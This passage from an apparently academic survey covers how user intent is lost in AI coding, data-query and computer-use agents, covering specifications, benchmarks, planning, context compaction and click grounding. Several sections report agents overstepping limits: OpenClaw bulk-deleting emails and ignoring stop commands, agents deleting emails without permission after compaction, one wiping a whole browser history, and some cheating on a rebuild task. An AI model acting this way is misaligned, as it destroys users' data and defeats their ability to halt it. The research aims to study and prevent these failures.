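Whichever kind someone chooses, only the user can say whether it is right. A program can be tested against its specification, but the specification has nothing to answer to except an intent in the user's head. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, express this with sets. Let *U* be the set of programs the user would accept, and ⟦s⟧ the set of programs that satisfy the specification *s*. No tool can test whether a program belongs to *U*, but a verifier may be able to test whether it belongs to ⟦s⟧. If the user's description is good and *s* captures it correctly, then

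⟦s⟧ ⊇ U

The two sets usually differ because the description leaves things out. "Create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify the file's contents, owner or permissions, so a program can satisfy the specification and still create a file the user can't use. If *s* rests on a misreading, ⟦s⟧ excludes programs the user would have accepted.

Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. It represents the request as a formal query that reads almost like English. Once the user confirms the query, the system checks a model's code against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. To set a variable called `key`, some programs searched for a line beginning with `key` instead of `key=`, which could overwrite an unrelated variable called `keys`. Few users would notice that error in the code, but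 they still have to notice when the query itself leaves out something they care about.

### Soundness and completeness

Only the user can give a final verdict on a specification, but tests can serve as a rough substitute. Lahiri measures two properties of a specification using tests that each pair an input *i* with a correct output *o*.

A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct behaviour. On a set of tests, this means that it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*).

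It is *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. To measure this, Lahiri changes each correct output to some other value *o′* and calculates

completeness = altered pairs (*i*, *o′*) that the specification rejects ÷ all altered pairs

Both measures are necessary, because a specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound but has a completeness of zero. In general, a misreading of the request makes a specification unsound, and an omission makes it incomplete.

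Neither measure requires a program, so a user can find a bad specification before anyone writes code to satisfy it.

Lahiri's best example concerns a function that finds the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. GPT-4's specification required the result to contain no repeats, and it also required, for every *x*:

x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

The dataset labels this specification "strong", but the formula only restricts what may be in the result and doesn't require anything to be there. An empty list satisfies it for any two inputs.

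Lahiri's 2024 prototype found the problem automatically. For the inputs [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct result is [4, 5]. When the prototype changed it to [6], the specification rejected it, as it should. But it accepted [4] alone and [5] alone, and its completeness score was 0.6. The repair is to change one symbol:

x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

The implication now holds in both directions, so the result must contain every common element. The specification rejects [4], [5] and the empty list.

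The prototype could process 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, and its scores agreed with the human ratings on most of them. It also found at least two more "strong" specifications that were too weak. One was meant to describe the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but it required only that no difference exceed the result, so it would accept a million for a list of small numbers. A few of the tests were also wrong, including one where someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

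The method depends on the quality of its tests and alterations. If the tests embody the same misreading as the specification, both scores can be perfect. An alteration may also produce another correct answer, such as [5, 4] instead of [4, 5] here, so a good specification won't always score 1. A verifier sometimes fails to prove true statements, which the prototype could wrongly count as a rejection. To reduce this risk, the prototype alters outputs only after the verifier has accepted all the correct ones.

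### Asking the user about disagreements

Another approach is to ask the user directly, with as few questions as possible. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which looks for inputs on which plausible programs disagree.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It scores each test by counting the candidates that pass and the candidates that fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. With six candidates, an even split scores 1, a one-to-five split scores 0.2, and a test that all six pass scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether it is right. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and can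 repeat the process. An even split is the most useful because either answer eliminates half the candidates.

For example, a user asks for a function that recognizes sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. Some candidate programs accept "aa_bb_cc" and others don't. If the user meant exactly two sequences, they say that the function should reject this input, which rules out several subtly wrong programs before they have to read them.

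The researchers tested this on 15 programmers, most of them PhD students. Each participant saw up to five suggested programs for a short task and had to identify the only correct one. Without TiCoder, they succeeded 40% of the time. When they first judged whether two tests were right, they succeeded 84% of the time and reported less mental effort.

In a third version of the assistant, participants had to supply the expected output themselves. They succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than 40%. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it. Half of those who had to work it out answered 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every program that gets the right answer.

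The study was small, and the researchers had chosen tests that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs, so it shows that good questions help but not how often a model will generate them. A larger simulation used each problem's known correct solution to answer TiCoder's questions in place of a real user, who would make more mistakes. Within five questions, the share of problems that the models solved with their first suggestion rose by about 46 percentage points on average.

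TiCoder also can't detect an ambiguity when every candidate program follows the same reading. If every candidate for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, no test will distinguish them, and the user is never asked which reading they meant. This may become more common as models improve, because better models might more often produce only programs that follow the most popular reading, even when the user meant the other one.

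### What models can specify and prove

Language models could already write some useful specifications several years ago. Lahiri cites a 2024 experiment by Endres and others on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Models wrote postconditions from natural-language descriptions, and these caught one bug in eight, including some missed by Daikon, a classic tool that infers such conditions from a program's runs.

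By 2026, models had become very good at proving a program correct once they had a specification. VeriContest, a benchmark of about a thousand programming-competition problems in Rust, appeared in May and scores specification, code and proof separately. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results for GPT-5.5, the best model the benchmark's creators tested. On the first attempt, it wrote correct code for 92.18% of problems and a good specification for 48.31%. Given both the specification and the code, it produced a valid proof for 13.95%. It completed all three stages from the description alone for 5.29%.

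Within five months, proof no longer looked like the obvious bottleneck. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems needed to cover the whole benchmark, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. They used Lean, whereas the benchmark uses a Rust verifier called Verus. The change of tool doesn't explain most of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 failed in Verus on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

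Opus 5.5 received the specification for each program, so it did not have to work out what the program should do. This is common in the field. *P³* (2026), a paper on planning programs and proofs together, compares eight benchmarks for verified code, and only two, Verina and Clever, require the model to write the specification. The other six therefore can't detect intent lost between the request and the specification.

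Evidence on how well models write specifications is weaker and mostly concerns older models. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six models from late 2025 and earlier on 164 short problems. Each specification had to accept hundreds of correct outputs and reject ten altered ones in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

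Those scores probably make the models look worse than they were. A specification counted as accepting an output only if a language model could prove that it did, and those proofs were often too hard. In the same check on specifications written by human experts, the best model completed the proofs for only 50 of the 164. The best model-written set passed on 46, so the scores may reflect the difficulty of proof in 2025 more than the quality of the specifications.

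A program can also pass verification without being checked against what the user asked for. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool then converts it to Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part that specifies what a program should return. Dafny had checked things such as whether these programs terminate, so the 99.1% is not the share of programs that do what the user asked. The model was following its prompt, where the example had no postcondition either.

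Requiring a postcondition helps, but the postcondition may be too weak. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' illustrations, the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes verification. Their own system makes every program refer to a separately written specification, yet 11% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures, although some of the tests could be wrong.

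### The right data and the wrong concept

People who ask questions about data rarely provide a specification, and they may never look at the query that produced the answer. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) studied an agent that turns English questions into database queries. They wrote 236 requests about finance, human resources and public safety. For 153 of them, the agent's query ran without errors but computed something other than what the request meant.

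One user asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, but the agent ranked them by total deaths. Suppose one intersection has had 1,000 collisions and four deaths, while another has had 50 collisions and two deaths. The second is ten times as deadly per collision, but the agent would rank the first higher. It correctly interpreted the request as a comparison of intersections and used the right data, but it computed a count instead of a rate.

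Mahmud and Kandogan sort the failures into five classes. The table gives an example of each.

| Request | What the agent computed | What Mahmud and Kandogan suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large withdrawals | Withdrawals over 10,000 | Withdrawals more than two standard deviations above the average |
| Recurring overdrafts | Any balance below zero | A pattern of overdrafts in the account's history |
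| Highest fatality rate | Total deaths | Deaths divided by the number of collisions |
| Most demanding jobs | Job titles with the most entries | Job titles with the toughest qualification requirements |
| Reportable transactions | Transactions over 50,000 | Transactions above the threshold in the relevant policy |

Errors like the first two were the most common. Failures to judge a value against the rest of the data made up 28% of the total, and failures to look at events over time made up 26%.

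The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the overall failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. The two researchers also decided what each request meant, and some of their verdicts are debatable. A cutoff of two standard deviations is a fixed rule, just as 10,000 is, and a bank employee who asks for unusually large withdrawals might be happy with everything over 10,000. That request is ambiguous, and perhaps the agent should have asked what was meant. Ambiguity does not excuse confusing a count with a rate, however.

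A more capable model would probably avoid the fatality error, but capability alone won't fix the problem in the last row. The threshold for reporting a transaction is in a regulation or a company policy and can't be inferred from the database, so the agent has to look it up or ask someone who knows.

### Passing the tests and meeting the request

Most coding benchmarks use tests as a proxy for the user's intent. Because tests are specifications too, they can be unsound and reject good programs, or incomplete and accept bad ones.

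SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI released it in 2024. It contains 500 problems from real Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the existing code, but not the tests that its change must pass. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer reported scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The audited problems were unusually hard, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark.

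The tests for 35.5% of the audited problems were too narrow. In one problem, the user wanted a code-diagramming tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A model that did what the user wanted but gave the function a different name would fail.

For another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

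A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing here is evidence that the model had memorized what the developers did, so it is a poor measure of how well the model interpreted the request.

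Tests can also miss things that the person who made the request cares about. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test that checks the output can't detect the difference. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the warning will be split between two places. The maintainer considered this serious enough to reject the change.

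In compiler correctness terms, the two versions have the same observable behavior. But the maintainer also intended the code to be easy to change, which isn't a property of any single run.

FrontierCode therefore combines tests with other checks. A language model adapts the tests to the names a solution uses, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the bug is fixed doesn't detect it. FrontierCode also limits which files the agent may change and uses a language model to review code quality.

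Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) puts more emphasis on conditions that the request implies but doesn't state. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. A thorough agent fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. A solution earns partial credit for quality and gets zero if it fails any essential requirement, so these scores are not the share of tasks solved.

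Outsiders can't easily judge whether those requirements are fair. Cognition sells its own coding agent and said in June that it didn't plan to publish the tasks. In its entry on FrontierCode 1.1, the research group Epoch AI labels the previous version "Not enough info". Cognition's standard for thoroughness is that an agent could infer the condition from the instructions and the existing code. If a maintainer's preference doesn't meet that standard, a model can lose points for failing to guess it, which is the same fault as in the test that required `get_annotation`.

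## From a goal to a plan and its steps

Someone can check a coding model's program before running it, but a computer-use agent turns the instruction into a list of subgoals and usually starts clicking before its user can check the list. If the list leaves out a condition from the instruction, the agent can violate it before anyone notices.

### Plan, act, check, replan

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, built a web agent with separate stages so that they could see which one failed. One task was to find the deals available at Great Escape, a park run by the theme-park company Six Flags. The agent works like this:

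1. A language model writes a plan. Here it had three subgoals: open the deals section, select Great Escape and extract the deals.
2. The model carries out one subgoal at a time, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. To select the park, it followed a search result for Great Adventure, which is a different park, and then failed three times to pick Great Escape from a menu.
3. A model checks the subgoal's postcondition by comparing the page and the record of actions with what the step should have achieved. It concluded that the agent had never selected the park.
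4. If a subgoal keeps failing, the model decides whether the plan is salvageable. If so, it lists only the steps that remain. Otherwise it starts again from scratch. The study allowed one round of this.

In the published prompts, the model chooses each action from the current subgoal, the page and the history, without the user's original instruction. A condition missing from the subgoal is therefore unlikely to affect what the agent clicks. The checker does receive the instruction and may detect the omission, but only after the agent has acted.

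### Deleting the whole history

In one task from *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 416 desktop tasks, an agent was asked to delete the YouTube entries from a browser's history and set about deleting the entire history. *OS-MAP* classes this as a planning failure in which the agent neglected a constraint.

The request has two parts, since the YouTube entries must go and everything else must stay. If H is the history before the task and H′ the history afterwards, then for every entry *x*:

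x ∈ H′ ⇔ (x ∈ H and x is not from YouTube)

A plan to "clear the history" guarantees only that the YouTube entries are removed, not that the other entries are kept. An empty history satisfies that guarantee, just as an empty list satisfied GPT-4's faulty specification for common elements. An empty history would also pass a postcondition such as "no YouTube entries remain". To catch the error, the check has to include the entries that the user wanted to keep.

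A plan can also keep only part of a constraint. One of Aghzal and colleagues' tasks called for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The matching step in the model's plan restricted the results to "2014 and earlier", which drops the lower limit and wrongly excludes 2015. Even the example of a good plan in their prompt is doubtful. For "Find the cheapest red t-shirt", it searches for red t-shirts, filters by low price and selects the top result. That shirt may not be the cheapest unless the site also sorts by price.

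The *OS-MAP* agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and the best completed 11.5% of the tasks, compared with 71.9% for people. The browser case therefore illustrates this error well, but it is weak evidence of how often current agents make it.

### Plans in English and in PDDL

Aghzal and colleagues measured how much intent is lost in planning, using 104 live-website tasks from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark. Experts had already marked the states that an agent must pass through to complete each task. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, turned these states into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand and used as the human plans.

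The same model then wrote its own plans, once in English and once in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). PDDL describes each action by its *preconditions*, which must hold before the action, and its *effects*, which hold afterwards. For example, a product search might have the precondition that the user is logged in and the effect that results are visible.

The model wrote the preconditions after the plan and was told to make them consistent with it, so even a bad plan could satisfy them. Any benefit of PDDL in this study probably came from its terse format rather than from formal checking.

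A language model compared the plans. It sorted each human step by whether one model step matched it, several split it up, one covered only part of it, or none corresponded to it. It also counted the model steps that corresponded to no human step.

| Share of steps (%) | English, first plan | PDDL, first plan | English, after replanning | PDDL, after replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched by one model step | 60.6 | 67.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 |
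| Human steps split into several | 29.5 | 22.7 | 33.8 | 19.6 |
| Human steps partly covered | 5.7 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Human steps missing | 4.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| Model steps that match a human step | 70.6 | 84.6 | 65.0 | 84.6 |
| Model steps that match none | 29.4 | 15.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 |

PDDL hardly reduces lost intent, although it looks clearly better before replanning. Missing and partly covered steps count as losses, but split steps don't, because splitting a step only adds detail. Together, the missing and partly covered steps make up 9.9% of human steps for English and 9.6% for PDDL. The pattern is similar for the two other models in the study, with 14.3% for English and 12.1% for PDDL on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 20.1% and 19.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

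PDDL does reduce surplus steps. The human plans averaged about three steps, compared with 4.4 for gpt-5-nano's PDDL plans and 5.5 for its English plans. The agent also took more actions per task with the English plans (11.9) than with the human plans (7.1). Some of the extra steps were useful, however. When the model split up a subgoal that the agent could not complete in one piece, the smaller steps were executable about 70% of the time.

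A step that matches nothing in the human plan isn't necessarily a mistake either. The human plan for the Six Flags task was to go to the park's page and then to its ticket store. It didn't include looking for deals, which were the point of the request.

### Following a good plan badly

Aghzal and colleagues next gave the agent the human plans, to rule out poor planning as the cause of failure. This is a substitution experiment, which a later section examines. The agent completed all the steps in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. It did only slightly worse with its own PDDL plans.

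The action format strongly affected the kind of error the model made. When the model had to write out each action and its target, 34.0% of its actions were invalid, often because it invented an element that wasn't on the page. When it chose from a numbered list of possible actions, the rate fell to 2.0%. A third format, which added broader actions such as searching Google or going directly to a web address, had a rate of 3.0%.

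A valid action can still be useless. The model tended to choose arbitrarily from the numbered list when it was unsure, and it fell back on searches and guessed addresses when given the broader actions. Of its jumps to an address, 32.0% led to nonexistent pages, and 16.7% of all actions took place outside the intended website. About a third of actions changed nothing on the page. In 10.4% of failures, the agent repeated the same action more than three times.

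The researchers caused part of this wandering, because their prompt for the broader format required the agent to begin by searching Google or going directly to a web address whenever it had no history.

### Replanning after a failure

Replanning made the plans less like the human ones. English plans became more fragmented, and the share of human steps missing from PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Yet the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks with either kind of plan. Aghzal and colleagues infer that a plan is easier to carry out when the model has already explored the site. This seems plausible, since a person who wrote the plan in advance may not have known that a menu would be unresponsive.

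The rise in missing steps may be partly an artefact. When replanning, the model is prompted to leave out steps it has already completed, and the comparison could count those steps as missing. But English plans showed no such rise, so this explains the whole change only if the model started over more often with English.

The gain in success is also hard to interpret, because replanning gives the agent a second attempt as well as a new plan, and the study did not test a second attempt with the old plan.

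### Is execution the bottleneck?

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck. The evidence is good for the agent they built, which failed at almost two-thirds of tasks even with a human plan. It is much less clear that the conclusion applies to other agents.

All three models were small, cheap and far behind the best models of late 2026. With human plans, success ranged from 17.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 36.4% for gpt-5-nano, so execution depends heavily on the model. The agents also read each page as text, so the study could not measure an error that agents working from screenshots can make, which is missing the button they are aiming for.

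The scores are rough. The judge, gpt-5-nano, was also one of the models under test. The researchers agreed with it on 43 of 50 verdicts about whole tasks and 41 of 50 about single steps. If errors at each step were independent, the judge would get all three steps of an average human plan right only about 55% of the time (0.82³).

The study also lacks the reverse experiment, in which a reliable executor, such as a person, follows the model's plans exactly. Without it, nobody can tell how many tasks would fail because of the plans alone.

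Other work suggests that planning matters more on harder tasks. *WebDART* (2026) describes an agent that divides each task into navigation, information gathering and execution, and revises the division as it sees new pages. The agent beat the previous best by up to 13.7 percentage points on a benchmark of complex chores, but only matched them on an easier one. In *On the Fine-Grained Planning Abilities of VLM Web Agents*, Jandial, Wang, Bajcsy and colleagues (2025) tested planning skills separately in nineteen models that can read images, and judged none of them reliable enough for web tasks.

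Execution was probably the bottleneck for small models on short tasks in 2025. As models get better at clicking, faulty plans and dropped constraints should account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Losing a rule as the context fills up

An agent can also start with the right constraint and lose it later. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long task nearly fills the window, the software running the agent typically has the model summarize the history, then discards the history and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. If the summary omits a constraint that exists nowhere else, the agent no longer has it.

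This may be what happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, in February 2026. Yue used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to tidy an email inbox. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue told it to suggest emails to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. On the real one, the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone, but the agent carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that it stopped only when Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes.

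Yue's explanation was that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. This is plausible but unconfirmed. In a follow-up included in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she found in the agent's files but did not yet know whether any remained. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. Perhaps the software did not pass on messages while the agent was busy. The agent later admitted violating the instruction, but a model could produce that apology from Yue's complaint alone.

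In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete and wait for permission. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorize anything. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

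The agent made unauthorized deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%), and in two of the 25 where the rule survived (8%). This is good evidence that losing the rule matters, although most sessions without it still ended without harm. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so keeping a rule in the context does not guarantee the agent will follow it.

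In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted rules of this kind into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Rules about how to reach an answer were lost most often. Stating a rule late in the conversation, repeating it or labeling it as important helped. On one dataset, the label raised the share of rules one summarizer kept from 9.1% to only 22.0%.

Their remedy works much better. A small model reads each of the user's messages, copies any lasting rule to a separate list and attaches the list to every summary. This preserved at least 90% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that complied with the rule rose from about 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance, to between 93% and 96%.

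The 17% figure probably exaggerates the problem for current products. Most of the summarizers were small open models, and many of the test conversations were separate chats on similar topics joined end to end, where a summarizer might take an early rule to belong to a chat that had already finished. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' constraints. But the losses were very uneven:

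| Kind of constraint | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizer keeps what is needed to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing what it mustn't touch. The agent can also recover much of what it was building by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

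Losses can also build up over repeated summaries. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet and no wrapping of the original. The summarization prompt asked for constraints to be kept, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each new summary draws on the last, so a rule that disappears rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so some of the apparent build-up may reflect which models were still producing summaries late in a run.

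For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting more often made no measurable difference to task scores, so a benchmark that scores only the finished work could miss these losses. But the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so forgotten rules can't explain why they started.

### Repairing a plan that the user can see

If the agent shows its plan, the user may be able to correct the plan partway through. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that displays the plan and lets the user edit it, type advice or draw on a screenshot. A correction changes only the steps the agent has not yet carried out. The system also proposes a repair by itself if the agent keeps repeating actions while the screen stays the same.

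The *PLOVER* study used 38 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Working alone in *PLOVER*, the agent partly completed ten tasks and failed 16. With an average of about two human corrections per task, 23 of these 26 tasks improved and 17 succeeded completely. Those 17 included all ten partial successes but only seven of the 16 failures.

Local errors were the easiest to repair. When the agent chose the wrong one of two similar menus, a sentence of advice or a circle drawn on the screenshot was often enough to correct it. Typed advice helped resolve 11 cases, while drawing on the screenshot and automatic repair each helped with nine.

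A bad initial division of the task was much harder to fix. In 12 of the 26 cases the agent drifted away from the task while carrying out its plan, and in four of those the plan itself had been wrong, including two of the three tasks that nobody could rescue. By the time the user stepped in, later steps already depended on the mistake, and editing the remaining steps could not undo it. The best time to check how an agent has divided up a task is therefore before its first click.

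These results are an upper bound on what ordinary users could do, because the first author, an expert on the system, made all the corrections. Some tasks might also have gone better on a second attempt without help, since 12 of the 38 supposed failures had already succeeded when the agent first tried them alone in *PLOVER*.

A user can read a plan without noticing that a constraint is missing. "Clear the browsing history" looks like a sensible step unless the user remembers asking to clear only the YouTube entries. *PLOVER* therefore also displays a short summary of the constraints the agent has inferred and updates it each time the plan changes. Venkatesan and colleagues did not test whether people notice when a constraint is missing from the summary.

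## From a step to a click

Even with a good plan, the agent still has to find things on the screen. For the step "open the transition panel", it has to work out which of dozens of small icons opens that panel and then click in the right place. It can lose the user's intent by choosing the wrong icon or by choosing the right one but clicking outside it.

### Turning a screenshot into coordinates

At each step, the software running the agent takes a screenshot and passes it to a model, along with the user's instruction and the last few actions. The model chooses a target and outputs a command such as `click(1888, 438)`. The software then moves the pointer to that point and clicks. Some agents use one model to choose the target and locate it, while others have a large model describe the target in words and a smaller one predict the point.

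Researchers usually test this ability by drawing a box around the correct element and counting a hit if the predicted point falls inside it. If the box runs from x₁ to x₂ across the screen and from y₁ to y₂ down it, the point (x, y) is a hit when

x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂

Any point in the box will do, because a button normally responds the same way wherever the user clicks it.

Small icons leave little room for error. If an icon is 24 pixels wide on a screen 1920 pixels wide, a model that aims for the centre can be off by 12 pixels to either side, or about 0.6% of the screen's width. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, the tolerance for the same 24-pixel icon falls to about 0.3%. If the software also shrinks the larger screenshot to 1280 pixels across to save computation, the icon is only 8 pixels wide in the image the model receives. An error of 5 pixels in that image becomes 15 pixels on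 the real screen, so the click misses the icon.

The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark tests models on screens like this. According to LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro Leaderboard*, it has 1,581 instructions for 23 professional applications, with high-resolution screenshots. The benchmark's own *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* counts icon and text targets separately, with 32 icons and 13 text targets for the chip-design program Quartus II. Icons tend to be harder because a model can read the word "Save" but has to know what a picture of a floppy disk means.

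### Scores in late 2026

The best models now hit most of these targets. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, compared with 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the two OpenAI models, the miss rate fell from almost one target in four to about one in fourteen.

ScreenSpot-Pro specifies what to click, so it can't detect an agent that clicks accurately on the wrong thing. OSWorld tests whole tasks. On its revised version, OSWorld-Verified, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks using only the screen, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The best system of any kind completed 90.2%.

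OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and agents need an average of about 318 tool calls for each, compared with about 30 in the original. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, while full completion requires all of them. Steel.dev has collected the results:

| Model | Partial score (%) | Full completion (%) | Conditions |
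|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | Anthropic modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | – | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5 | – | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2 | – | Offline tasks only |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9 | 32.0 | Meta's own agent software |

The conditions differ too much for a fair ranking, but the gap between the two scores is clear. Muse Spark 1.3 passed two-thirds of the checkpoints but finished only a third of the tasks. One task is to submit a reimbursement claim, and a claim that is two-thirds correct may be little use to the user.

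### Four kinds of failure

Task scores don't reveal why an agent failed. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sorted the failures of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, into four kinds:

- *Cognitive failure*: the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or its own progress. For example, it may stop early because it assumes that a failed action worked.
- *Visual state misunderstanding*: the agent misreads the screen, perhaps believing that a dialog is open when it is closed.
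- *Hidden operation blindness*: the agent can't find a control that appears only after it opens a menu or uses a shortcut. One agent that needed to create a bookmark folder pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar.
- *Grounding error*: the agent intends to click the right target, but its coordinates miss.

The last definition covers only translating a chosen target into a command. An agent that picks "Fade" when the user asked for "Dissolve" has made one of the other errors, even if it matched the description to the wrong picture.

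A language model assigned the labels, and it could label a mistake as a grounding error only if the agent's stated reasoning named the right target. This is a sensible way to distinguish choosing the wrong target from missing the right one, but it relies on the agent describing its target accurately. The rules also count repeated clicks on the right area as grounding errors if they change nothing. Some of those clicks may have landed correctly on a program that failed to respond, or on a screen that had just changed.

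The most common failure differed between benchmarks. On OSWorld, the judge found cognitive failures in 82.6% of tasks, visual misreadings in 73.1%, hidden operations in 67.1% and grounding errors in 27.5%. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, grounding errors were the most common at 70.0%, while hidden operations were at only 8.0%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to web pages having many small targets but usually showing their controls directly. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions instead of whole tasks, visual misreadings were the most common at 45.1%.

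These percentages are shares of all tasks or actions, including successful ones. One failure can have several labels. For example, an agent that had to stream a video in the media player VLC reached the right dialog, misclicked the Play button and then assumed the video was playing. The misclick is a grounding error, and the false assumption is a cognitive failure.

On OSWorld the labels overlap so much that they are little help in identifying causes. The agent succeeded at 18.3% of the tasks, so almost every failed task must have had the cognitive label. The four rates add up to about 250%, so a typical failed task had three of the four labels. The judge did not decide which error came first or whether fixing it would have saved the task. The WebForge figures are also uncertain, because the sample had only 50 tasks and the agent completed just one.

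### Helping an agent remember

Choi and colleagues then gave the agent a visual memory, made up of screenshots from earlier runs of similar tasks. They expected the examples to help it recognize where it was and what to do next. The table shows the results on OSWorld.

| Memory | Success (%) | Cognitive (%) | Visual (%) | Hidden (%) | Grounding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 27.5 |
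| Full screenshots | 20.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 36.1 |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 32.1 |
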